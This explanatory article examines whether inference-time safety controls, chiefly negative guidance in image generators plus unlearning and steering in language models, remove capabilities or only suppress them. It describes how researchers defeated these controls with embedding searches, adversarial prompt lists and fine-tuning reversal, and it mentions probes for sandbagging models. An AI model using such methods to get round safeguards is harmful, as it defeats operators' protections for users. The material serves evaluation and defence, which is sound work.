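# Do Negative Guidance, System Prompts, Activation Steering and Attention Manipulation Remove a Model's Capabilities or Only Suppress Them?

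## What are these controls, and what would it mean to remove a capability?

A trained AI model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for computing with them. Training sets the weights, and they don't change in ordinary use. The inputs, such as the user's words, the operator's instructions, and random noise, vary from run to run, as do the intermediate numbers the model computes, called activations. A developer who wants a model to stop drawing nudes or explaining how to culture a pathogen can therefore change the weights through more training, or change the inputs or activations during each run.

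Four safety controls act on the signals passing through a model and leave its weights unchanged. A negative prompt tells an image generator what to leave out of the picture. A system prompt gives the model the operator's instructions before the user's input. Activation steering adds a chosen vector to a language model's activations or subtracts one from them. Attention manipulation changes which parts of the input can influence which parts of the computation. All four take much less work than retraining, and an operator can withdraw any of them immediately. The dispute is over whether these controls remove the underlying ability or leave it intact but suppressed.

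The four controls have no standard shared name. "Conditioning-channel control" is used here as a label for any control that changes the signals shaping a model's computation at run time but leaves its weights unchanged. "Conditioning" often refers only to the prompt, but here it also covers activations and attention. Researchers more often use the terms "training-free" or "inference-time", where inference means running a trained model. The group includes the image-generator control in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) and the activation control in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026). The "inference-time interventions" of Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, are a broader class that also includes filters that inspect the finished text. These filters fall outside the group because they act after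 the model has run.

### From weights and signals to an output

Today's language models are mostly transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the input into a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors up through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vectors, computes something from them with its own weights, and adds the result back in:

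new vector = old vector + layer's output

Each layer only adds to a running vector at each token position, so that vector carries what the layers have computed so far. Researchers call it the residual stream, an idea that goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

The model alternates between attention layers and feed-forward layers. An attention layer moves information between positions. It computes a score for every position before the current one, turns the scores into proportions that sum to one, and blends information from those positions into the current one in those proportions. A feed-forward layer then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the last position's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

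A system prompt enters at the bottom of this stack as extra tokens, and it affects the answer only because later positions attend to it. Activation steering changes the residual-stream vector x partway up the stack. It replaces x with x + αv, where v is a direction that represents some concept and α is a chosen strength. A variant deletes the direction by projection, replacing x with x − (x·v)v, where v has length one. Attention manipulation changes the attention scores. If a word's share of attention falls to zero, later positions stop receiving information directly from that word.

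Text-to-image diffusion models work differently. Developers add random noise to pictures and train a network to predict that noise. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise, then repeatedly runs the network and subtracts part of the predicted noise until a picture remains, a process called denoising. Modern systems commonly denoise a compressed version of the image and decode the result at the end, as *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) describes. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, which enter the denoising network through cross-attention layers spaced along it. In these layers, each part of the image receives a mixture of the text vectors, weighted by how strongly they correlate with the image features at that spot, as the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains.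 A control can act on these layers too, for instance by muting one word of the prompt.

To strengthen the pull of the prompt, developers add classifier-free guidance. At each step the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without, and the software combines the two. *How Much To Guide* (2025) gives the rule, which in slightly simplified notation is

guided prediction = ε(x) + w · [ε(x, c) − ε(x)]

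where x is the noisy picture, c the prompt, ε the network's noise prediction and w the guidance scale. At w = 0 the prompt has no effect. At w = 1 the result is the plain prediction with the prompt, and above 1 it goes past that prediction. If the network predicts 0.2 at some point of the picture without the prompt and 0.5 with it, a scale of 3 gives 0.2 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.1.

A negative prompt reuses the same rule. It replaces the no-prompt prediction with the prediction for the unwanted concept, so that each step moves away from that concept (Pham, Marshall and colleagues, 2023, *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*). Safe Latent Diffusion is a more elaborate form of negative guidance. The strength of its guidance varies from step to step, depending partly on how much the prediction for the user's prompt differs from the one for the unwanted concept. Neither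 method changes the model's weights.

### What counts as a capability, and as its removal

The activation control in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* lowered a language model's accuracy on WMDP-Cyber, a multiple-choice test of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, from 43.10 to 26.47 percent. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 58.90 to 58.05 percent. Each WMDP-Cyber question has four options, so the model did little better than guessing, which would score about 25 percent. The control did not change the model's weights, so whether it removed the hazardous knowledge depends on whether removal is defined by test scores or by the weights.

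Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, distinguish the capabilities a model exhibits from those it possesses. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it would do so under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the ability. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask for the work of a professional translator, but it could not include a French–English dictionary. This definition covers only prompts. For controls that act in several places, a slightly wider definition is that a capability is what a model can be brought to do with modest effort, as distinct from what it does by default. "Modest" has no exact value, so a claim that a model lacks a capability means little without an account of how hard someone tried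 to elicit it.

Suppression means that a behaviour no longer appears in ordinary use, but the means of producing it remain in the model. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines "behavioral suppression" similarly, as blocking an output while the influence behind it remains potentially recoverable.

Removal is harder to define. A capability has been removed when restoring the behaviour takes about as much effort as teaching it to a comparable model that never had it. The standard has to be comparative, rather than total inability, because even a model that was never trained on a subject will guess some answers correctly, infer others from related knowledge, and learn the rest if trained.

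Research on machine unlearning, the attempt to make trained models forget, has long used a comparison of this kind. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for methods whose result is nearly indistinguishable from a model retrained without the data to be forgotten. They observe that the lowest score is not always the best, because a blanket refusal can bring measured overlap with the correct answer close to zero, while the retrained model might well have given a partly correct answer. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, add that deleting particular examples is too weak a goal when the target is a behaviour. An image classifier retrained without two of its pictures of circles will still classify circles correctly if plenty of others remain. The right reference for a behaviour is a model that never trained on any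 instance of it.

Such a reference does not always exist. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that a skill as general as edge detection may arise from many different training examples, so there is no natural subset to leave out. Even when a reference is possible in principle, it may be impractical to build. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that retraining a modern large language model from scratch is computationally infeasible and that evaluators rely on proxies. Direct comparison is possible with smaller models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters (individual weights) with and without selected subjects, so they could compare each treated model with one that had never seen the material.

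### What remains open when the weights are untouched

By these definitions, a control that leaves the weights unchanged removes nothing from them, and no experiment is needed to show this. Anyone who can switch the control off can restore everything it suppressed. Yoon and colleagues draw this conclusion about all inference-time interventions, which they regard as external filters. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) counts an operator's ability to reverse methods that act on a model from outside as one of their advantages.

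The user of a hosted service, though, cannot turn the control off. Three questions remain open about the model with the control on. Can anyone elicit the capability while the control is in place? Is the capability still represented inside the running model, and does the model use that representation? If a developer builds the control into the weights, for example by training the model to behave as though a certain system prompt were always present, does a small amount of further training undo it?

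The answers to these questions can differ. A control might stop every user who tries to get past it even though the forbidden answer can still be read from the model's activations. Researchers therefore test each question differently. They use recovery tests to see whether users can still reach the capability, probes to see what the running model represents, and fine-tuning to test controls that have changed the weights.

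### Recovery tests

In a recovery test, a tester tries to get the capability back without removing the control or changing the weights. The tester's access matters as much as the result. Pham and colleagues tested seven methods for erasing concepts from Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator. They assumed an adversary with far more to work with than someone typing into a web page. This adversary knew the erasure method, had example images of the concept and a fair amount of computing power, and could inspect the weights and do anything except change them.

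A single ratio makes results on different scales comparable:

recovered fraction = (score after recovery − score under the control) ÷ (score without the control − score under the control)

In an invented example, an image generator draws a recognisable church in 80 of 100 attempts without a control and in 20 of 100 with one. After a tester searches for better inputs, it succeeds in 65 of 100 attempts with the control still in place. The control lowered the score by 60 points and the tester recovered 45 of them, so the recovered fraction is 0.75. This fraction can exceed one if the search raises the score above the model's ordinary performance. It is unstable when the control barely lowers the score, because the denominator is then close to zero.

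A high fraction may come from the tester's input rather than from the model. Some searches refine an input over many rounds, using the wanted answers as a guide, and the resulting input may contain those answers, much like the dictionary in the translation prompt. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much room there is for this. An earlier test had used an optimised string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000, and a string of that length can hold roughly 1,500 bits. Given this string, a model that had undergone unlearning correctly answered nearly 55 percent of just under 1,300 four-option questions. Recording that many answers takes about 1,430 bits, so the string could have held them all. It is much less certain that it did, because the search had used fewer than ten questions.

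Feng and colleagues therefore tested this by training a small model on the test questions until it overfitted and optimising a string against it. They then placed the string before the same questions for the ordinary version of the model, which had undergone neither the extra training nor any unlearning. Its accuracy rose from 39.9 to 53.8 percent. They attribute the gain to information carried in by the string, but the ordinary model may also have been capable of more than its default score suggested. Under either explanation, a gain of that size in a model that had undergone unlearning would not prove that the unlearning had merely hidden something. Feng and colleagues recommend that testers inject as little information as possible. A stronger safeguard is to run the same search on a model that never had the capability. Pham and colleagues did something close to this with concepts absent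 from training, and their search worked much worse.

Low fractions are even harder to interpret. Greenblatt and colleagues note that there might always be a prompt that nobody has found. A tester who only searches over inputs can therefore never conclude that the capability is absent. RMU, an unlearning method that trains a model so that hazardous prompts produce disturbed activations, held up well against many automated attacks but failed against handwritten ones. Deeb and Roger (2024) cite this case in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* as a reason not to rely on prompts alone.

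Image models behave similarly. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish models that avoid a concept from models that have lost it, and they applied several tests to the same edited models. In one case, two separate searches over inputs failed to bring back a church, but adding extra random noise during denoising, with the same prompt and random seed, brought it back. If they had stopped after the input searches, they would have recorded the concept as gone. A failed recovery therefore supports a claim only about the recovery methods, access and time that the tester covered, which is the limit Xu and colleagues set for empirical removal claims in general.

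### Probes

Recovery tests measure a model's outputs. Researchers can also examine its activations with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a concept from them. They record activations for many labeled inputs, fit a simple rule that separates the labels, and test the rule on new inputs. If the answer can be read from the activations with a probe but is missing from the output, the model still carries the information as it runs.

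Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, built a probe for sandbagging, which is when a model scores below its ability on a test because of a prompt or its training. He took multiple-choice questions that the model normally answers correctly, recorded the residual stream activations at the last token of each option, and averaged the difference between those for the correct option and those for the wrong ones. For a new question, the probe ranks the options by how far their activations lie along the direction given by this average, and the top one counts as the model's internal answer.

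Random guessing would get 25 percent of these questions right, but the probe picked the right option 28 to 40 percent of the time even on questions that the models could not answer under normal conditions. That range serves as the baseline for a model that never had the capability, so a probe has to score above it, not just above chance, before its success is evidence that a capability remains.

A probe can score well while detecting the wrong thing. A simpler probe in the same study scored 0.985, but it was detecting the answer the model was about to give, and it fell to chance when Dingeto tested it on cases that separate the model's output from its internal answer.

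A probe may also find information that the model does not use, because a classifier can detect a trace in the activations that no later layer reads. Intervening on the activations can test for this. Dingeto added the probe's direction to the residual stream at the tokens of a wrong option and counted how often the model then chose that option. A version of Google's Gemma model did so 18.9 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent for random directions of the same size. So the model does use the information the probe finds, although about four times out of five the intervention did not make it choose the wrong option.

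A probe can also miss knowledge that a model still has, and this error matters just as much for questions of removal. Probes read activations, and information can be in the weights without appearing in the activations of a particular run. Deeb and Roger again cite RMU models, on which probes reach only low accuracy even though the right prompts still elicit the knowledge. A probe's failure to find knowledge is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is absent.

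### Fine-tuning reversal

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a small set of examples. If it brings back a suppressed behaviour, this is called fine-tuning reversal. Learning a skill normally takes a great deal of data, so if a handful of examples restores one, the model probably never lost it. This test suits controls that a developer has written into the model's weights. If the control is outside the weights, switching it off takes less work.

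To check the argument, Greenblatt and colleagues built models that were known to have a hidden capability. They trained these password-locked models to perform well only when the prompt contained a specific password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration, without the password, often recovered most of the performance. Inferring a hidden capability from such a recovery is less safe when a model's history is unknown because, as Greenblatt and colleagues say, it may be unclear whether fine-tuning brings out a hidden capability or teaches it again.

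Deeb and Roger tested whether unlearning removes facts from a model's weights. They applied unlearning to a set of facts, fine-tuned the model on four-fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. They chose facts that don't help in guessing one another, such as the years of separate historical events, so any rise in accuracy on the held-back facts must come from information still in the weights. For information learned in pretraining, the main phase in which a language model learns from text, the models recovered at least 88 percent of their original accuracy.

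Deeb and Roger's 88 percent is the treated model's accuracy after fine-tuning divided by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. Unlike a recovered fraction, it doesn't subtract a starting score. On four-option questions, if the treated model stayed at 25 percent and the original scored 70 percent, the ratio would be 0.36 even though the treated model had recovered nothing, while the recovered fraction would be zero. The ratio does have the advantage that both models go through identical training. Anyone who reports a recovered fraction after fine-tuning should also fine-tune the original model in the same way.

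Facts that look independent may not be. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small language model, on multiple-choice questions about some of the invented authors in a benchmark released after the model. Its accuracy then rose on questions about other invented authors, whom it could not have known about, because regularities in the questions had leaked between the two sets. Training on material unrelated to the suppressed subject avoids most of this problem. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that such training could almost completely restore the performance that two unlearning methods had removed, which re-teaching explains poorly.

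Whether a method counts as erasing knowledge or suppressing it can depend on the test. Dingeto classes RMU as erasure because the kinds of prompts he considers no longer recover the knowledge, and his probe's results fall to the level seen on questions the model never knew. Deeb and Roger recover most of the accuracy by fine-tuning models after RMU, so they conclude that the method hid the information. If the standard is how much training the model needs to relearn the knowledge, Deeb and Roger's result is the relevant one, and RMU counts as suppression.

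The number of training steps a model needs to recover a capability doesn't show whether the recovery was easy unless there is a baseline for comparison. Deeb and Roger complain that earlier relearning tests had no reliable one. Roland and colleagues retrained every model on the same amount of text, which was 512 sequences or about half a million tokens in their main experiments, and compared the treated models with models trained on filtered data. With much more data or computing power, they expect partial recovery even from a model that never saw the subject. Suppose a treated model climbs back to 60 percent on some test. If a model that never saw the subject reaches 58 percent after the same retraining, the treated model's score isn't evidence of leftover ability. If it reaches only 30 percent, the treated model had a head start, most likely from knowledge that the treatment left behind.

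Even a well-matched comparison of relearning speed can mislead. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) showed that a model's weights can be rewritten in forms that give identical outputs but learn at different speeds under the same training. In their experiments, changing the form closed the relearning gap between a model trained on filtered data and one trained on all the data, and in another run reversed it. Relearning speed therefore depends partly on the form of the weights, so slow recovery under one training procedure does not establish that a capability was removed.

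## Does negative guidance stop an image model from knowing what it must not draw?

To keep an unwanted thing out of a picture, negative guidance first computes what the model would predict if someone had asked for it. The network repeats that prediction at every denoising step, with the same weights it uses for everything else. Negative guidance therefore depends on the model's knowledge of the concept. Experiments can show how well it keeps the concept out of the picture when someone tries to make the model draw it.

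Image generators were given negative prompts because they handle negation badly. In *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024) note that asking Stable Diffusion for a gentleman from the 1800s without a mustache almost always produces a man with one. The usual remedy is to type "a mustache" into a separate negative prompt box, and they report that all publicly available models rely on some version of this. Blocking nudity or violence in the same way is harder, because the user may want what the operator is trying to exclude.

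### Three ways to combine the predictions

Let e be the network's noise prediction with an empty prompt, p its prediction with the user's prompt, and n its prediction with a description of the unwanted thing. With w for the guidance scale, the classifier-free guidance rule given earlier becomes

plain guidance = e + w(p − e)

A negative prompt puts n in both places where e stood:

negative prompt = n + w(p − n)

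Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, keep e as the starting point and subtract a separate safety term:

Safe Latent Diffusion = e + w[p − e − m(n − e)]

The weight m takes a separate value for every number in the prediction. It is zero wherever p exceeds n by more than a set threshold, which is meant to avoid changing parts of the picture that have little to do with the unwanted concept. A momentum term carries over some of the push from earlier steps. The method comes in four strengths, from weak to max. The weaker three skip the first 7 to 15 steps so that the layout of the picture can form, while max starts immediately and uses a far higher threshold. Schramowski and colleagues observed that where the uncontrolled model would draw a nude, the medium strength produced a figure in a bikini and the two stronger ones produced a figure in something closer to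 a dress.

A real prediction contains thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how the rules differ. In this example, the first stands for the scene and the second for the forbidden concept. The empty prompt gives e = (0, 0). The user asks for both the scene and the concept, so p = (1, 1). The unwanted description gives n = (0, 1), and the scale is 7.5.

plain guidance: (0, 0) + 7.5 × (1, 1) = (7.5, 7.5)

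negative prompt: (0, 1) + 7.5 × (1, 0) = (7.5, 1)

empty-prompt starting point, n subtracted at equal strength: (0, 0) + 7.5 × (1, 0) = (7.5, 0)

The third line is the rule e + w(p − n). Safe Latent Diffusion reduces to this rule when m is 1 everywhere and there is no momentum term. With the negative prompt, the second entry ends at 1 rather than 0 because the calculation starts from the forbidden prediction.

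With a negative prompt, the result always equals plain guidance minus (w − 1)(n − e), so in the example the second number drops by 6.5 whatever the user typed. If the user asks only for the scene, p = (1, 0) and the result is (7.5, −6.5), a strong push away from something that would not have appeared anyway. If the user's prompt evokes the concept twice as strongly as the operator's description does, p = (1, 2) and the result is (7.5, 8.5), a strong push toward the concept. Koulischer and colleagues object to fixed-strength guidance for this reason, and think the push away should be strongest close to the unwanted concept and fade to nothing far from it.

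In ordinary use, the controls reduce unwanted images. Schramowski and colleagues compiled I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that real users had written and that were likely to produce inappropriate images. Without a control, two automatic classifiers judged 39 percent of the resulting images inappropriate. A negative prompt cut this to 18 percent. Safe Latent Diffusion cut it to 19 percent at medium strength and 9 percent at maximum strength. The classifiers also flag about 9 percent of harmless images, so few inappropriate images may have remained at maximum strength. However, hardly any of the prompts had toxic wording, and nobody had written them to defeat the control.

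### Guidance collapse

Suppose that a user finds a prompt whose prediction is (0, 1), the same as the prediction for the unwanted description. The difference p − n is then zero, and the negative prompt returns

(0, 1) + 7.5 × (0, 0) = (0, 1)

which is the forbidden prediction itself. Jain, Shibuya and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression*, call this failure guidance collapse. The user's text need not resemble the operator's list of banned words, because only the network's predictions enter the rule. A string of near-nonsense can cause a collapse if the network responds to it as it would to the word "nude".

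Collapse is a matter of degree because the distance between the guided prediction and n is always w times the distance between p and n. The push away from the concept therefore shrinks steadily as p and n approach each other. Jain and colleagues measured the distance between p and n during denoising for harmless prompts and for adversarial ones, which testers had built to get nudity past a safeguard. The distance fell below 1.0 with a probability of 0.39 for the adversarial prompts and 0.10 for the harmless ones.

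Their remedy, TraSCE, has two parts. The first is to start from the empty prompt, as in the third line of the example. When p and n coincide, the result is then e, the prediction for no prompt, and the software draws something unrelated to the request. The second is to adjust the noisy picture whenever p and n are already close, to bring them closer. This deliberately causes a collapse, which the first part has made harmless.

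The test used Ring-A-Bell's three sets of 95 adversarial prompts, which an automated search had produced without access to the attacked model's weights. With no control, 85 to 94 percent of the prompts produced a nude image. A standard negative prompt reduced this to 18 to 35 percent. Changing the starting point brought it down to 4 to 12 percent, and the second part of the remedy to 1 to 2 percent. The first change only subtracts one more n − e, but it removed most of the failures that the negative prompt had left.

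But the improved method took 14.3 seconds per image instead of 5.5, and when Jain and colleagues used it to suppress one kind of object, a classifier's accuracy on the other kinds fell from 78.2 to 55.8 percent. Violence was also much harder to suppress than nudity. Of 750 adversarial prompts for violent images, 99.6 percent produced violent images with no control, 94.8 percent with the standard negative prompt, and half with the improved method. Jain and colleagues warn that automatic detection of violence is noisy, but the standard negative prompt's reduction of under five points is hard to call suppression.

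### Recovering a concept while the guidance is on

Pham and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4 for the founding recovery test of these controls. Their testers could inspect the model's weights but not change them. They searched for an embedding, the vector that represents a word at the model's input, and adjusted it until the model drew the concept shown in a set of example images. An embedding found this way may not correspond to any word that someone could type.

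The ordinary form of this search failed against both the negative prompt and Safe Latent Diffusion. Pham and colleagues succeeded only after they adapted the search to match the guided prediction with the control on to the model's guided prediction for the concept with the control off. This change also bears on the worry that a search can supply the concept through the input, because the target was something the model could already draw when given the concept's name.

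They ran the test on ten kinds of object, such as churches, chain saws and French horns, and on the faces of Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie. For each object or face, they generated 500 images and counted how many of them an automatic classifier recognised. The scores below are average percentages, and the last column gives the recovered fraction defined earlier.

| Control and target | No control | Under the control | After recovery | Recovered fraction |
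|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative prompt, objects | 77.9 | 28.6 | 76.2 | 0.97 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (medium), objects | 77.9 | 23.0 | 79.5 | 1.03 |
| Negative prompt, faces | 90.9 | 44.7 | 73.2 | 0.62 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (medium), faces | 90.9 | 5.0 | 72.3 | 0.78 |

For objects, the search reversed nearly all of the controls' effect on average, but the results varied by object. Under the negative prompt, the search raised chain saws from 4.0 percent to 82.8 percent, well above the 68.6 percent that the uncontrolled model scored from the word alone. Parachutes recovered only to 77.2 percent, compared with 96.2 percent originally. Cassette players are useless as evidence because the uncontrolled model scored just 6.4 percent on them.

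The lower fractions for faces could mean that the controls held back part of the capability, or that a single learned vector captures a face less well than it captures a chain saw. The table can't distinguish between these explanations because its comparison uses prompts that name the person. Running the same search on the uncontrolled model and scoring the faces it produced would distinguish between them.

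The second column shows the scores when the user names the object with no attempt at evasion. French horns still appeared in 62.4 percent of images under the negative prompt. Five methods that edit the weights did better on this test, with averages between 0.04 and 10.6 percent, but the search got past those as well.

Safe Latent Diffusion resisted best at its max strength. Pham and colleagues could counter the weak and medium strengths, and the strong one in most cases, but often not max. They note that max can completely change the content of a picture, so some of its resistance comes from no longer drawing what the user asked for. Schramowski and colleagues had found little harm on ordinary prompts, where about 64 percent of the people they asked judged the max images at least as good as the uncontrolled ones. The two findings are compatible, since max has far more to change when the prompt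 calls for the unwanted concept. Pham and colleagues also found that the resistance depended on how much computer memory they used. Safe Latent Diffusion's safety term builds on its own earlier values, and tracking them takes a lot of memory, so they used an approximation. More memory made the approximation better and the search more successful.

Pham and colleagues checked how the search handles concepts missing from training, using an unmodified model and four film characters. The search worked well for Sonic and Miles Morales, who appear often in the kind of data the model was trained on, and much worse for Gwen Stacy and Spider-Man 2099, who appear rarely or not at all. They also trained two small models on handwritten digits, one without any zeros, and the search produced worse zeros from that model. This supports the view that the search mostly finds what is already in the model. The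 support is weak because the results are sample pictures without scores, which can't be compared with the 0.97 figure, and because they come from the ordinary search with no guidance in place.

Pham and colleagues showed that the embeddings they learned on models treated to forget Van Gogh's style also produced that style in the original Stable Diffusion. An embedding that produces the same style in both the treated and the untreated model relies on something the two share.

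Someone typing into a web page cannot submit a vector, so the adversarial text prompts are a better guide to what that user can do. Results with those prompts are more mixed. In Jain and colleagues' comparison, a negative prompt stopped about two-thirds to four-fifths of the Ring-A-Bell prompts that had worked without it, while Safe Latent Diffusion at medium strength stopped almost none. A negative prompt can therefore fail nearly completely against a tester who has the weights and still block most of the prepared prompts that a member of the public might copy.

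### Guidance needs the concept it suppresses

If the network did not represent the unwanted concept, its prediction for a description of that concept would be about the same as for an empty prompt. In the example, n would become (0, 0), and the negative prompt would give (0, 0) + 7.5 × (1, 1) = (7.5, 7.5), the same as plain guidance. The safety term in Safe Latent Diffusion would also vanish because it contains the factor n − e.

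Schramowski and colleagues write that their intervention would be impossible if the model had not learned something about inappropriate content in training, so they advise against removing all such content from the training data. They also note that someone could use the same knowledge to produce mainly inappropriate images by reversing the direction of the guidance.

A model that lacks a concept normally needs no guidance against it. A problem arises when words no longer call up the concept but some other input still does. Developers can create this situation by accident if they train a model to unlearn a concept and then add a negative prompt as a second layer of defence. Shin, Na and colleagues (2025) tested this combination in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They started with versions of Stable Diffusion that had been trained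 on pairs of unsafe and safe images, with different strengths of unlearning. They then added either Safe Latent Diffusion or SAFREE, a method that shifts the vectors of the user's prompt away from a list of unwanted words.

For nudity, methods that use a list of unwanted words added little to unlearning. One unlearned version of the model blocked 71.6 percent of the Ring-A-Bell prompts on its own, the same share with Safe Latent Diffusion, and 68.4 percent with SAFREE. In a version with stronger unlearning, SAFREE lowered the share from 92.6 to 84.2 percent. The word lists did help where unlearning had been light. In the version with the lightest unlearning for violence, Safe Latent Diffusion raised the share of blocked prompts from 18.7 to 58.0 percent, presumably because the violent words had kept most of their meaning.

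Shin and colleagues then used Pham and colleagues' search method as a defence. They recovered an embedding for the unlearned concept from each treated model and gave it to the guidance method in place of the words. In the version that had blocked 71.6 percent of the nudity prompts, Safe Latent Diffusion now blocked 98.9 percent and SAFREE 95.8 percent. The guidance differed only in how it described the unwanted concept, using an embedding that still reached the concept instead of words that the unlearning had disconnected from it.

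The method is a weaker defence than those figures suggest, because stronger guidance also changes the image more, and an operator could have achieved nearly the same results with stronger unlearning alone. With the recovered embedding as guidance, the model with the lightest unlearning blocked 93.7 percent of nudity prompts and scored 0.71 for similarity to the original model's images. A model with stronger unlearning and no guidance blocked 92.6 percent and scored 0.70.

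A vector can only steer a picture away from nudity if the network's response to it resembles nudity, and Shin and colleagues found such a vector in every model treated with unlearning. One of these vectors produced a harmful image when used as a prompt for the original Stable Diffusion. The unlearning had broken the link from the words to the concept but left much of the concept in place.

Schramowski and colleagues tested their guidance method on Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered sexual content out of the training data before training the image network. Filtering and guidance together worked better than either alone. This is consistent with guidance depending on the model's knowledge of the concept, because the filtering had not removed all of that knowledge. The filter had not covered the text encoder, and the filtered model still produced some of the unwanted images,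 so it had evidently kept enough of the concept for guidance to use.

### Guidance that adapts at every step

Since 2023, researchers have improved negative guidance mainly by varying its strength with the state of the picture. Koulischer and colleagues multiply the strength by P/(1 − P), where P is the estimated probability that the unfinished picture contains the unwanted thing. The factor is 1 at a probability of 0.5, 9 at 0.9 and 99 at 0.99. Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal Guidance*, object that such a steep rise magnifies any error in the estimate. They also doubt that the probability is well defined for free text, since no one can describe the category "everything except nudity".

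Concept Removal Guidance replaces the probability with a score. Leaving out the weights for individual steps, the score is the squared distance from p to e minus the squared distance from p to n. It is high when the user's prompt has moved the prediction far from the empty one and close to the unwanted one. The score is 2 − 1 = 1 for the prompt in the example, p = (1, 1), and 1 − 2 = −1 for the innocent prompt, (1, 0). For the prompt that causes guidance collapse, (0, 1), it is 1 − 0 = 1, so the score is still high where a standard negative prompt fails. If the score passes a threshold, the method subtracts a multiple of n − e from p, in proportion to how far the score exceeds the threshold. Otherwise it leaves p unchanged.

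This makes the model its own detector, so the control depends even more on the model's knowledge of the concept. It works considerably better than a fixed negative prompt. Choi and colleagues report that on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1 to 16 percent of adversarial nudity prompts still succeeded, depending on the prompt list, compared with 66 to 95 percent without a control. For violence, 25 to 30 percent still succeeded. On two newer models, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3, 2 to 9 percent of the nudity prompts succeeded.

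Kim, Kim and Park (2026), in *Safety-Guided Flow*, describe unwanted content with images instead of words. Their method pushes the image being generated away from 515 stored unsafe images, and the push gets stronger as the image gets closer to them. This is a partial exception to the rule that guidance draws on the model's own knowledge, because the stored images supply the description. In the nudity tests, however, they added the method to Safe Latent Diffusion or SAFREE, which both rely on words.

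Researchers disagree about when to apply negative guidance. Kim and colleagues found the fewest failures when they applied it only during the first fifth to two-fifths of denoising, and more when they moved it later. Koulischer and colleagues' guidance factor instead starts low, because early pictures are mostly noise, and rises once the concept becomes recognisable. *VSF* (Guo and Du, 2026) cites an earlier finding that applying a negative prompt too early can add the unwanted object to the picture. The disagreement may come from different targets. Kim and colleagues want to change what the whole picture shows, which the model determines early, whereas a negative prompt against a mustache can only work once a face has begun to form.

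The most recent of these methods, *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026), is also added to Safe Latent Diffusion or SAFREE. At each step it estimates how strongly the current state points to the unwanted concept and how much a correction would damage the rest of the picture. It then applies a direct correction, a gentler one, or none. Its tests share their baseline figures with those of Kim and colleagues, so the results fit in one table. The table shows the percentage of adversarial nudity prompts that still succeeded on each of three published lists.

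| Control | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7 | 80.9 | 96.2 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 48.1 | 62.9 | 88.1 |
| with Safety-Guided Flow | 22.8 | 35.3 | 29.7 |
| with Decoupled Safety Control | 8.9 | 6.0 | 16.9 |
| SAFREE | 27.8 | 35.3 | 60.1 |
| with Safety-Guided Flow | 5.1 | 16.4 | 42.3 |
| with Decoupled Safety Control | 2.5 | 13.7 | 16.7 |

Failure rates from different test set-ups are not comparable. Jain and colleagues reported that 1 to 2 percent of Ring-A-Bell prompts got past TraSCE. When Choi and colleagues tested the same method, 16 to 22 percent did, hardly better than with fixed negative guidance in their tests. The two groups used different lists of unwanted words and different detector settings. The sampler, the routine that turns noise predictions into denoising steps, also affects the rate. In Choi and colleagues' tests, changing the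 sampler cut TraSCE's failure rate on one list from 29.1 to 13.9 percent.

A larger uncertainty is that nobody had fitted the prompts to the defences being tested, because all these prompt lists are older than the 2026 controls. Pham and colleagues' ordinary search also failed against a plain negative prompt, but succeeded once they adapted it to account for the negative prompt. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive prompts may still defeat their method. A failure rate of 2.5 percent therefore measures protection against known prompts. Repeating Pham and colleagues' fitted search on the new controls would be a harder test.

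### Models that run without this guidance

Many fast image generators, such as Flux Schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, do not use classifier-free guidance, so a negative prompt has no effect on them. Developers make these models by distillation, training them to reach in one to eight steps a result that normally takes 20 or more. Guo and Du report that forcing guidance on produces oversaturated images and, with very few steps, can blend the wanted and unwanted descriptions instead of excluding the unwanted one. In their example, a winter landscape generated with "lake" as the negative prompt still contains a lake.

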